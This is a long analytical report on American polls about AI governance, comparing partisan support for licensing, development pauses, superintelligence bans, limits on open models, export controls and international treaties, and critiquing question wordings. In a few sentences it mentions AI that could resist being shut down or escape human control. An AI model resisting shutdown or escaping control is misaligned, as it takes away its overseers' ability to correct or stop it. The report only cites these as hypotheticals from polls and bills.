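In the Maryland survey, Republicans and Democrats both found the warning about the power of bureaucrats the most convincing of the five opposing arguments, well ahead of the one about prices. In the 2024 version, 74% supported a new federal agency to enforce AI rules and oversee development, 7 points less than supported the test. Support among Republicans was lower, at 68%. James Caridi-Doyle of the research organisation RAND points out that researchers have paid little attention to whom the public would trust to oversee powerful AI.

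People may also support a power in principle but hesitate over its use. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) shows that 80% of adults would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. But when Verasight asked the same adults who should generally have the final say if the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the company, and 35% were not sure. Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) were about equally likely to choose the government. Verasight interviewed them during a public dispute between the administration and the AI company Anthropic, which may have made the question feel less abstract. A licensing law would give the government the final say over every model the law covered.

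## Pauses, bans and slower development

A licensing agency would stop a model only if it failed an examination. A pause or a ban would stop a whole class of models before anyone had examined them, which asks more of people who like what AI can do or want the United States to stay ahead of China. Headlines about slowing AI often merge support for these measures with much milder opinions. Polls ask four separate questions:

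- Is AI developing too fast?
- Should its development slow down?
- Should development stop until someone has shown that it is safe?
- Should some kinds of AI never be built?

Someone who supports a pause, a ban or slower development does not necessarily support the other two. For example, a person may want to ban machines smarter than people but let all other AI develop at full speed.

Most of the recent evidence, including eight of the polls below, comes from September 2026. That month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the top US companies to cooperate on slowing down, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. The polls from that month may therefore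 have measured support for slowing AI at a high point.

### Too fast

In AP-NORC's poll of 24 to 28 September, 76% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 64% of all adults thought AI was developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders report that 27% of all adults thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a lower figure from another September poll, in which half of 1,502 registered voters said AI was moving too fast. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. The sponsor had no obvious reason to want a low number, so the 14-point difference probably comes from the wording or the sample.

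The 22-point party gap in AP-NORC's poll is also weak evidence of which safeguards people want. About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reports similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. A Republican who thinks the pace is about right may still want the government to ensure that people can control AI.

### Slowing down

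CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave adults four options for what US companies should do. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, so 77% wanted at least a slowdown.

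In the same poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. At least 9% of the sample therefore supported the standards despite a possible slowdown but did not choose a slowdown for its own sake.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 80% chose "careful development" of AI to address potential risks and effects within the United States, while 19% chose "rapid advancement" to keep a global lead (Fox News, 2025). The result is often presented as support for slowing down, as in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), but the question wasn't about slowing down.

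A voter who believes that American companies can be both careful and quick would choose the second option. The results by age hint that this question and the one about pace measure different attitudes. In this poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to choose careful development, but in other Fox polling the over-65s were more likely to say that the use of AI is moving too fast.

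Balara reports that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose careful development but gives no percentages. The published totals still limit how large the gap can be. Republicans and Republican leaners made up 41% of the sample, and 20% of the sample did not choose careful development. Even if all of that 20% were in this group, 51% of the group would still have chosen it. The true figure is almost certainly higher, because this calculation assumes that every Democrat and independent chose careful development.

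A simpler question produced a small party gap. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, asked whether they most prioritise safety or innovation in AI. Among Democrats, 80% chose safety and 10% chose innovation. Among Republicans, 73% chose safety and 18% chose innovation. The difference on safety was within the margin of error. As with Fox's question, people could choose safety without accepting any particular delay.

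### Stopping until AI is safe

Calls for a pause became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter. In it, the institute asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In polls that spring, more people generally supported the pause than opposed it.

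Other early polls asked about related ideas, and people may remember the results as support for a pause. A 2024 TIME article cited earlier polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 82% preferred to slow AI development and 8% wanted to accelerate it. In the same polling, 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans thought US policy should try to prevent AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, concluded from its 2024 results that people did not see stopping AI development as an option.

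Recent polls make stopping look much more popular, but the level depends on the choices that people had.

| Survey | What people could support | Other choices | Share in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A pause on advanced AI plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | Oppose | 68% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | An immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Oppose, or neither support nor oppose | 64% |
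| Politico, September 2026 | A pause to reduce risks | Keep building for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slow down, or one of two other options | 30% |

The four surveys also differ in their samples and in exactly what would stop. Still, the order of their results is what one would expect if many people accept a pause but prefer something milder. It also fits the AI Policy Institute's June result, in which 66% preferred required standards to a ban on more powerful systems.

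Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans supported the proposal.

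This is the best evidence here that a pause has majority support in both parties, but it has two weaknesses. Respondents had to give a single answer on a package of measures, even if they wanted only one of them. The bill also defines superintelligence partly by its ability to resist being shut down, and few voters would defend a machine that could do that. Common Dreams doesn't give the question's wording, so it is unclear how much of this definition respondents heard, or whether they knew that Sanders was behind the bill. If they knew, the Republican figure is more impressive. The 9-point party gap is close to the margin of error for a sample of this size.

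Politico's poll suggests the opposite about Republicans. The London firm Public First conducted the poll online from 13 to 15 September, interviewing 2,064 adults. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% said AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce risks, while 31% favoured continuing because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The poll reports answers by 2024 vote, not by party.

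| Politico, September 2026 | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% |
| Pause development | 58% | 44% |
| Keep building | 28% | 40% |

The 14-point gap on the pause is probably real. If each group was about a third of the sample, the margin of error on the gap is between 5 and 7 points, depending on how heavily Public First weighted the data. Among Trump voters, the 4-point lead for a pause is within the margin of error, so they were about evenly divided.

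Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to want a pause, and this could be mostly because they saw more danger. They were 10 points more likely to see at least a moderate risk and 14 points more likely to want a pause. The remaining 4 points are too few to show that the two groups disagree about what to do when they see the same risk. Extreme worry wasn't partisan. Seventeen percent of adults thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, and Landymore reports an even split between the two groups of voters.

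The two surveys suggest that a majority of Republicans will support a pause when it is part of a bill to ban superintelligence, and that Trump voters are divided when the alternative is the benefits of more advanced AI. Neither survey settles whether most Republicans want a pause. The Politico figures are also somewhat uncertain because of the phrase "good enough". A person could want a pause while thinking current AI is poor, or think it works very well and still want more.

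### Never building superhuman AI

The Future of Life Institute commissioned the most detailed survey on prohibition from the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. The survey covered 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, a year before the warnings of September 2026.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) includes the descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI that respondents read. Expert-level AI would pursue complex goals on its own and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, from running research projects to drafting contracts. Superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks and could improve itself. Respondents also read that developing either kind was controversial, with proponents pointing to benefits and critics to risks.

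The descriptions make the answers easier to interpret, but they may also have influenced them. Respondents were told that many AI researchers expect the move from expert-level to superhuman AI to be rapid, perhaps within weeks. That forecast was contested, and anyone who believed it had an extra reason for caution. The survey covered benefits as well as risks: 67% considered solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to.

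The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey in which people chose one position on each kind of AI. 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it is proven safe and controllable.

| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
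| Total | 57% | 64% |

Fewer than a third of respondents wanted a permanent ban on superhuman AI, so citing the 64% as support for one roughly doubles the real figure. The larger part of the 64% made their opposition conditional on proof of safety, which they may have taken to mean anything from a few months of tests to a standard that no developer could ever meet.

The report doesn't give the percentage of each party that held these positions. It does show that 16% of adults would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and that 47% of this group were Republicans. If Republicans were about two-fifths of the sample, roughly 19% of them held this view, compared with 14% of everyone else. Both are small minorities, only about 5 points apart.

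A later poll by the same firm found similar opposition. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Bryson Gillette interviewed the voters at the end of September 2026. Opposition was 64% in 2025, but that year's question included an option for people who would allow superhuman AI once it was safe. Some of them may not have called themselves opponents in 2026, so the fall to 58% isn't evidence that opposition is weakening.

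### Supporting everything at once

The 2025 survey also asked people to rate several approaches to advanced AI separately, from strong support to strong opposition, and the results are hard to reconcile. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and about as many people supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. Regulating it like software came third. An immediate pause until AI is proven safe had 64% support.

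At least 37% of adults supported both an immediate pause and slow, heavily regulated development, since the smallest possible overlap between two groups in the same sample is the sum of their percentages minus 100. Some of them may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, which would be consistent.

The overlap in support for regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software is harder to explain. The software approach ranked above the pause, so it had at least 64% support, and at least 37% of adults must have backed both approaches. A law could not require approval before an AI model's release, as with a new medicine, and also allow its release without approval, as with most software.

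Bryson Gillette scored adults on how much they knew about what AI can already do. Among the lowest-scoring 15%, heavy regulation was the most popular approach and an immediate pause came second, yet 39% supported unrestricted development, the least restrictive approach. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so some of them must have supported both.

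Respondents were probably answering a weaker question than the one advocates have in mind. When a question offers no alternative, "support" may mean only that an approach sounds acceptable, or better than whatever the respondent imagines is happening now. The word "regulation" may have been enough to win support for "regulation like software". Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes, would also push all the figures up.

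Asking people to pick one position removes much of the contradiction. In the low-scoring group, 39% supported unrestricted development when it was a separate item. When they had to pick one position, 21% chose normal or rapid development for expert-level AI and 23% chose it for superhuman AI, though these options were worded differently.

Support for the restrictive items should be discounted in the same way. The 64% who supported an immediate pause would accept one, but many of them would accept slow development instead. The 64% who opposed superhuman AI without proof of safety are better evidence, because they had to reject the more permissive positions to give that answer. The two figures are identical by coincidence, so a headline that cites "64%" could refer to either.

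Party differences were slight even in the ratings. Democrats and Republicans both rated heavily regulated development highest. Democrats put the pharmaceutical model second and the software model third, while Republicans reversed that order. An immediate pause didn't make the top three in either party, though it did among women, people without a college degree and households earning under $50,000.

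### The price of falling behind China

President Trump opposes slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. If his supporters share that concern, the party gap in support for slowing or pausing AI should widen when a question mentions China. Survey results depend a good deal on how the question mentions China.

Some polls measure only how important people consider competition. In AP-NORC's September poll, slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China extremely or very important, compared with 8 in 10 for human control. Labow reports that the parties diverged on competition with other countries. But respondents rated each priority separately, so they did not have to choose between them. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, 59% considered competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. At least 23% of adults must have held that view while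 also opposing the development of superhuman AI without proof of safety.

Other polls present speed as a way to get ahead of rivals, and large majorities prefer caution. In Fox's poll, caution won 80% to 19%. In a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 people, reported by TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

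That question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, which made caution easy to choose even for someone worried about foreign rivals. Another question in the same survey included an option that combined keeping the American advantage with restraining AI. Half wanted the country to use its lead to stop anyone from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing requirements, while 23% wanted to build as fast as possible to outpace China.

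Support for slowing AI development looks weaker when it could mean falling behind. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's account of its September poll. Although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping a lead. Goddard's headline claims that fear of China drives polarization, but a difference between voters on one question can't establish that. The poll would need to compare answers with and without the mention of China.

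In an undated survey, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, measured support for limiting AI development before and after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Before, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. Afterward, 50% wanted limits and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible.

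Limits lost 16 points after respondents were given the argument, a larger effect than any measured for the red-tape and innovation arguments against testing. Limits still led by 17 points. Because the same people answered twice, the true effect could be larger, or smaller if some guessed that the pollster expected them to reconsider. The survey also did not give them a counterargument, such as that an American system could itself escape control.

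Before being given the argument, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats supported limits. The project's summary doesn't give the later answers by party, but it does show that Republicans were more likely to find the argument plausible. Among Republicans, 47% agreed that leadership by the Chinese Communist Party was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home, compared with 37% of Democrats.

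Those figures allow a rough estimate for each party. Overall, 43% accepted the premise and support for speed rose by 14 points, equivalent to about a third of those who accepted it changing their minds. If that rate were the same in each party, support would rise by about 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats, widening the party gap by about 3 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Republicans who fear China might be easier to persuade than Democrats who do, in which case the gap would widen more.

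| Question | Mentions rivals | Democrats | Republicans | Higher party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | No | 76% | 54% | Democrats by 22 |
| Pause instead of building on (Politico, September 2026) | No | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | Democrats by 14 |
| Pause and superintelligence ban (Data for Progress, September 2026) | Not known | 72% | 63% | Democrats by 9 |
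| Safety over innovation (*Trump and AI*, September 2026) | No | 80% | 73% | Democrats by 7 |
| Limits on rapid development (America's New Majority Project, undated) | No | 64% | 66% | Republicans by 2 |
| Careful approach over being first (AI Policy Institute, June 2024) | Yes | 75% | 75% | Level |

The widest party gap in the table comes from a question that mentions no downside, and the parties were level on the one that clearly set caution against an international race. The table therefore doesn't support the idea that the gap opens when a question mentions a downside. Mentioning China probably does widen the gap a little, because Republicans find the threat more convincing and Trump voters more often put the lead first. But the published figures don't show how much, and Harris and Trump voters were already 14 points apart on a pause when the only stated downside was losing the benefits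 of better AI.

Timing complicates the comparison. The level result dates from June 2024, when Trump was out of office. By September 2026 he was president and publicly opposed to slowing down, so Trump voters who prioritized keeping the country's lead may have been following him as much as weighing the threat from China. Mentioning China to only a random half of a sample would help separate these influences. Like the polls on testing, none of these polls quantified the drawback, which here is how far behind the country would fall.

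## Open models and limits on who can get the technology

Unlike a pause, limits on open models would let a company build a model but not give it away. Pollsters have asked about these limits far less often than about pauses or testing. The AI Policy Institute asked Americans directly about open models in September 2023 and May 2024, and both times more people opposed opening powerful models than supported it. A search found no direct questions from 2025 or 2026.

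### What respondents need to know first

A company that keeps a model's parameters on its own servers can block a user, fix a fault or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the parameters, anyone can download a copy, run it and retrain it to behave differently. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* lists outside oversight, faster progress and less concentrated control as advantages, and a growing potential for misuse as a danger. Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024) gives the critics' main worry, that nobody can stop malicious use after an open release. A fair survey question has to mention the benefits of wider access and less dependence on a few firms, as well as the loss of any way to recall the model.

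Pollsters can't assume that respondents know any of this. In *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, the AI Policy Institute says it expected most people not to know what a model's "weights" (its parameters) are, so it simplified the question "at a slight cost of technical precision". The expectation is reasonable, but the loss of precision may be more than slight. In its 2024 question, the institute defined open source models as ones whose code is public, which makes them sound like ordinary free software. The code alone is of little use without the parameters or the means to train new ones.

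The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reports that people in the field, too, confuse "open weights", where the parameters are accessible, with "open source", which also requires code, data and suitable licensing. The word "open" also has positive connotations, so people who have never thought about AI models may still respond well to it, just as they may be put off by a mention of biological weapons.

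### The polls of 2023 and 2024

YouGov interviewed 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll. The institute's *AIPI Survey* covered 1,053 people on 3 May, almost certainly in 2024, and has the only figures by party on the question.

| Should powerful AI models be open source? | Yes | No | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, September 2023 | 23% | 47% | 30% |
| All, May 2024 | 15% | 56% | 29% |
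| Democrats, May 2024 | 25% | 48% | 27% |
| Independents, May 2024 | 15% | 48% | 37% |
| Republicans, May 2024 | 5% | 74% | 21% |

The 2024 question first described the debate over open source models, which anyone can use and alter because the code is public. In its summary, supporters argue that access "democratizes AI" and spreads its power and benefits among the masses instead of concentrating them in a few hands. Opponents say that the models are becoming dangerous, that bad actors could use them to build biological weapons or spread propaganda, and that powerful models must be controlled. The question then asked, "Should we open source powerful AI models?"

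The question presented arguments from both sides, which many AI polls do not do. But the opponents' argument used a vivid example while the supporters' was abstract, and neither included the fact that a release is permanent. The word "we" is a bigger problem, because a respondent who answers no may want a law against open release or may only think that companies would be unwise to do it. The 56% therefore does not measure support for a legal restriction.

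Among Democrats, 48% opposed open release, which is short of a majority but almost twice the share who supported it. More than a quarter said they didn't know.

The 26-point party gap on open models exceeds its margin of error, which is about 12 points if each party made up about a third of the sample. But Republicans in this May panel were also much warier of AI in general. 76% of them agreed that it would be good to stop or significantly slow AI progress, compared with 43% of Democrats, and the share of Republicans "mostly excited" about AI rounded to zero. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson 2024) reports no such divide in a poll two months later, when 31% of Trump voters and 30% of Biden voters wanted the strictest approach to regulation. Anyone who quotes the party gap on open models should therefore warn that the May panel may have recruited unusually wary Republicans.

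Citing the institute's June 2024 poll, TIME reported that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI, but gave no figure. TIME described open source as the view that companies should be allowed to release their models, which is different from the view that they should release them.

The July poll that Robertson describes tested an argument popular on the right, that open models protect free speech. Respondents chose between more secure models that guard against Chinese competition and less secure ones that might protect free expression, and they favored the more secure models by 43 points. Robertson concludes that few people share the free-speech case for open models. That goes a little far, because respondents could choose free expression only by also accepting "less secure" models. But when the same poll asked them to choose between staying ahead of China and keeping Americans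 safe from AI, they favored safety by 15 points.

31% of Trump voters agreed with JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, that open source was a remedy for political bias in AI. Robertson calls this support lackluster but doesn't say how many disagreed. The 31% could be anything from a clear minority to nearly half of those with an opinion, because many voters may have been unsure. On another question in the poll, 33% of Trump voters agreed, 37% disagreed and 30% weren't sure.

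### No direct question since the Chinese models

These polls predate the rise of Chinese models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, and its chat app became the most downloaded on both Apple's and Google's app stores, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. The Open Source Initiative reports that Qwen, another family of Chinese models, is the most common starting point for other models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

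In 2024, a respondent who opposed open models could picture American companies keeping dangerous technology to themselves. The same restriction now would leave Americans and everyone else free to download Chinese models. The 2024 answers don't show whether someone worried about China would now want to ban those models or want American companies to publish better ones.

The June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute (2026) has 35 questions and ARI's May poll of Republicans has ten, but none of them is about open models. The closest is a January 2025 question about making it illegal to export powerful models to China and other potential adversaries. The AI Policy Institute listed a threat to open source models among the critics' arguments, along with harm to innovation, a burden on small companies and higher costs. Overall, 63% of respondents supported the ban, 15% opposed it and 23% were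 unsure. Support was similar in both parties, at 62% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. Because the question included all four objections, we can't tell how much weight respondents gave to the one about open source.

Industry sources don't supply the missing evidence. McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI* draws on a survey, run with the Mozilla Foundation and another foundation, of more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries, who choose software as part of their jobs. Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support* bases its title on comments about open models submitted to officials, and acknowledges that its claim about who opposes restrictions covers only those who commented. Such commenters are a tiny, self-selected part of the public.

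Two past polls by one advocacy group found that more Americans opposed than favoured making powerful models open. They don't establish what either party thinks now, or that a majority of either party wants a law.

### Export controls are a different question

Advocates who need a current number may cite one of the many polls on export controls. In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked about limiting the sharing of AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries. Supporters said this would protect national security, and critics said it could hurt American companies and push other countries to build their own industries. Overall, 64% were in favour, 16% were against and 19% weren't sure.

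A week later the AI Policy Institute polled another 1,023 likely voters about three bills in Congress (*Export Control Toplines*, 2026). Its *Export Control Crosstabs* (2026) shows that the sample included 371 Democrats and 337 Republicans, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points on the gap between the parties.

| Item, June 2026 | Format | Democrats | Republicans | Higher party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
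| Export controls on AI software and hardware | Support or oppose | 61% | 72% | Republicans by 11 |
| Chip Security Act: exporters check for and report diverted chips | Support or oppose | 57% | 68% | Republicans by 11 |
| MATCH Act: allies' companies follow US limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China | Support or oppose | 59% | 77% | Republicans by 18 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act: more oversight by Congress of chip exports | Support or oppose | 63% | 72% | Republicans by 9 |
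| Keep AI from enemies, over developers' freedom to innovate | Forced choice | 77% | 74% | Democrats by 3 |
| Keep AI from enemies, over faster innovation | Forced choice | 66% | 69% | Republicans by 3 |
| Restrict sales for security, over helping companies sell | Forced choice | 64% | 66% | Republicans by 2 |

Majorities of both parties supported every item. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support each of the four specific controls, while support for the three general goals was about equal. The two "enemies" questions reversed the order of the parties, but both gaps are well within the margin of error.

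The party gap is widest on the only one of the three bills whose description named China. That fits the idea that security arguments appeal more to Republicans. So does a June 2026 Pew Research Center finding that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats consider it important for the United States to lead in AI. But the bills differ in other ways, and the differences between their party gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

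None of this transfers easily to open models. Export controls cover what a company sells or gives to a foreign buyer, and most people probably picture chips or a contract. Publishing a model makes it available in every country at once, so a strict ban on exporting powerful models to China would also forbid open release. *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) makes this connection in warning policymakers against using export controls to restrict open models. Respondents who heard only about keeping technology from Russia and China had no reason to think of open release.

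Republicans who support a measure aimed at China might oppose the same restriction if a poll described it as stopping Americans from sharing free software, or as protecting the largest technology companies from competition. Democrats might also react differently to an argument about corporate power. No poll has tested these descriptions on random halves of a sample, so the size and even the direction of any effect are guesses.

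### A balanced question

A better question would avoid "open source" and "weights", describe what happens in ordinary words and ask about the law:

> Some companies publish their AI models, so that anyone can download, run and change them. Others keep their models on their own computers and control who uses them.
>
> Publishing a model lets more people study and use it without depending on a few large companies. But once people have copies, the company cannot take the model back, even if someone uses it to cause serious harm.
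>
> What should US law do about American models that cost more than $100 million to train?
>
> Let companies decide whether to publish them
>
> Let companies publish them only after they pass a government safety test
>
> Forbid companies to publish them
>
> Not sure

The middle option is for people who want a safety test but not a ban. Reports of the results should keep the last two positions separate, because combining them would count supporters of testing as opponents of open models.

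Just before the options, a random half of the sample should also read that Chinese companies already publish powerful models that Americans can download. Comparing the two halves would show whether this information makes people more willing to let American companies publish their models or more eager to restrict them.

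## International agencies, treaties and coordination

A US law on open models would not stop anyone from downloading Chinese ones. To restrict those too, governments would have to agree on rules. Pollsters have asked Americans about such agreements in several ways, and three of the results seem to conflict.

In the Maryland survey of summer 2025, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning autonomous weapons, with a United Nations agency to enforce it (Program for Public Consultation, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2025). In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute survey, 49% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats favoured working with other countries on shared safety standards. But in a May 2026 Fox News survey, about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulations with other countries, while about 6 in 10 Republicans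 wanted to act independently.

Depending on the poll, then, the parties agree, differ slightly or take opposite sides.

### Three wordings compared

Fox News (2026) asked the shortest question, which gave voters no arguments and had them choose between coordinating and acting independently. Interviewers pressed anyone who answered "both" to pick one, and voters overall split 51% to 49%.

| | Maryland, 2025 | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Fox News, May 2026 |
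|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Weapons that fire without a human decision | Safety standards for the most advanced AI | AI regulations in general |
| Partner | Other nations, with a UN agency | "Other countries" (allies only in the supporters' argument) | "Other countries" |
| Alternative | Oppose | Oppose, or not sure | Act independently |
| Read beforehand | A briefing and four arguments | One argument from each side | No arguments |
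| Democrats in favour | 77% | 55% | About 60% |
| Republicans in favour | 75% | 49% | About 40% |
| Party gap | 2 points | 6 points | About 20 points |

The Maryland and Fox polls differ in every row of the table, so comparing them can't show which feature matters. The institute's poll is more similar to Fox's, since both asked about AI rules and "other countries", less than a month apart.

Chance may explain part of the difference between the two surveys' party gaps. The institute's 6-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points. Fox counts leaners with the parties, so its sample includes roughly 410 Democrats and 400 Republicans, and its gap has a margin of at least 7 points. The two gaps differ by about 14 points, with a margin of about 12 on that difference. Fox published only "6 in 10" for each party, so the difference before rounding could be a few points smaller or larger.

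The remaining difference is mostly among Republicans. The institute let people answer "not sure" and Fox did not. Excluding those answers, Republicans in the institute's poll supported shared standards by 60% to 40%, while Republicans in Fox's poll rejected coordination by about the same margin. Democratic support was similar in both, at 66% in the institute's poll and about 60% in Fox's. Something in Fox's question, interview or sample made Republicans much less favourable to cooperation but had little effect on Democrats.

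### A treaty on weapons

The Maryland question was only about weapons, and this difference is the easiest to overlook. Under the treaty, an AI weapon could still locate and track a target, but only a person could order it to fire. Member nations would disclose how their weapons use AI, let the UN agency inspect them, and press other nations to adopt the ban. The treaty would not affect chatbots or companies' newest models. The 75% therefore measures Republican support for a weapons treaty, not for international AI regulation in general.

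Respondents rated four arguments before they answered, and the Program for Public Consultation published the ratings by party.

| Argument | Democrats convinced | Republicans convinced |
|---|---|---|
| For: weapons without human control could kill many civilians | 83% | 81% |
| For: nobody can know how such weapons will behave until they are in battle | 75% | 78% |
| Against: AI weapons are more accurate, and countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage | 58% | 65% |
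| Against: existing treaties already ban weapons that kill indiscriminately | 62% | 68% |

The UN did not appear in either opposing argument. A critic in the Senate would probably raise its role first, objecting to foreign inspectors examining American weapons, and the survey doesn't show how many Republicans that objection would persuade. The last question was only about a treaty, though respondents had just reread the full proposal, which included the agency.

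The summary that respondents reread also began with the statement that the US "is actively working with other nations" on the treaty. The US government actually opposed such a ban and had been developing these weapons since 2023, according to the program's own press release. Some respondents may have thought they were endorsing existing policy.

Support for the treaty was 81% when the program first asked, in February 2024. By the later survey, it had fallen from 85% to 77% among Democrats and from 77% to 75% among Republicans. The party gap therefore narrowed from 8 points to 2, though chance could explain that change. Between the same two surveys, Republican support for domestic tests, audits and disclosure rose by 8 to 10 points. Republicans may have trusted the government more with Trump running it, which would not be expected to raise their support for a treaty that gives power to the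 UN. This explanation is tentative because the two surveys used different panels.

### An agency to inspect AI projects

The 2024 survey also contains the best American evidence on public opinion about an international agency for AI itself. The proposed agency follows the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The Program for Public Consultation credits the idea to OpenAI, the UN secretary-general António Guterres and the scientist Gary Marcus.

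The Program for Public Consultation asked voters about a treaty under which member countries would set rules for "large-scale AI programs" and an agency would inspect each country's projects and help to fix problems. The rules would aim to ensure that operators could always shut a program down, that it was secure against hacking and misuse, and that it did not cause major unintended harm. Overall, 77% of voters were in favour, including 84% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans.

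Large majorities in both parties expressed support, and the 13-point gap between them is well outside the margin of error for a sample of 3,610 voters. The briefing may have raised support in both parties, because it cited a survey in which more than half of AI experts saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. It also reported that other experts found such fears unrealistic.

Because the same people answered both treaty questions, this survey gives a rough measure of how much a treaty's subject affects the partisan gap. The gap was 8 points for weapons and 13 for AI programs. That 5-point difference is just outside its margin of error of about 4 points, so the parties probably differ slightly more over AI in general than over weapons. But the arguments shown with each question also differed. One that voters found convincing was that international agencies may abuse their power,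 which could have put off Republicans. Even if the subject accounts for all 5 points, most of the difference between Maryland's 2-point gap and Fox's 20-point gap remains unexplained.

The program did not repeat the agency question in 2025, so the most direct result on an international AI agency dates from February 2024, when a Democrat was president.

A search turned up no US poll with party figures on two other proposals, a treaty to limit superintelligence and a joint research laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre that many governments fund together. The Data for Progress result on banning superintelligence concerned an American law, and a voter could support that law without wanting a treaty, or support it only if China signed a treaty.

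### Independence as the alternative

The answer "act independently" is a more appealing way to turn down cooperation than "oppose", because respondents can choose it without being against shared standards.

The figures suggest that some Republicans would accept shared standards but prefer independence when a pollster offers it. In the institute's poll, 33% of Republicans opposed shared standards and 18% weren't sure. If all of them had chosen independence in Fox's poll, they would have made up 51% of Republicans, but about 60% chose it. So if Republicans in the two samples held similar views, at least 9% or so would accept shared standards but prefer independence.

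A 2025 Gallup survey, described by Vigers and Lall, offered more options and had a similar result. People could choose to develop AI with a broad coalition of friendly countries, with a few of the closest allies, or independently. 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans chose the broad coalition. Yet only 19% of Republicans wanted to work independently, and more of them preferred one of the two groups of allies. Neither of Fox's two options fits a Republican who would work with only a few close allies. Gallup asked about developing AI, though, and people may be less keen to work with other countries on regulation, where partners mostly bring constraints rather than money and talent.

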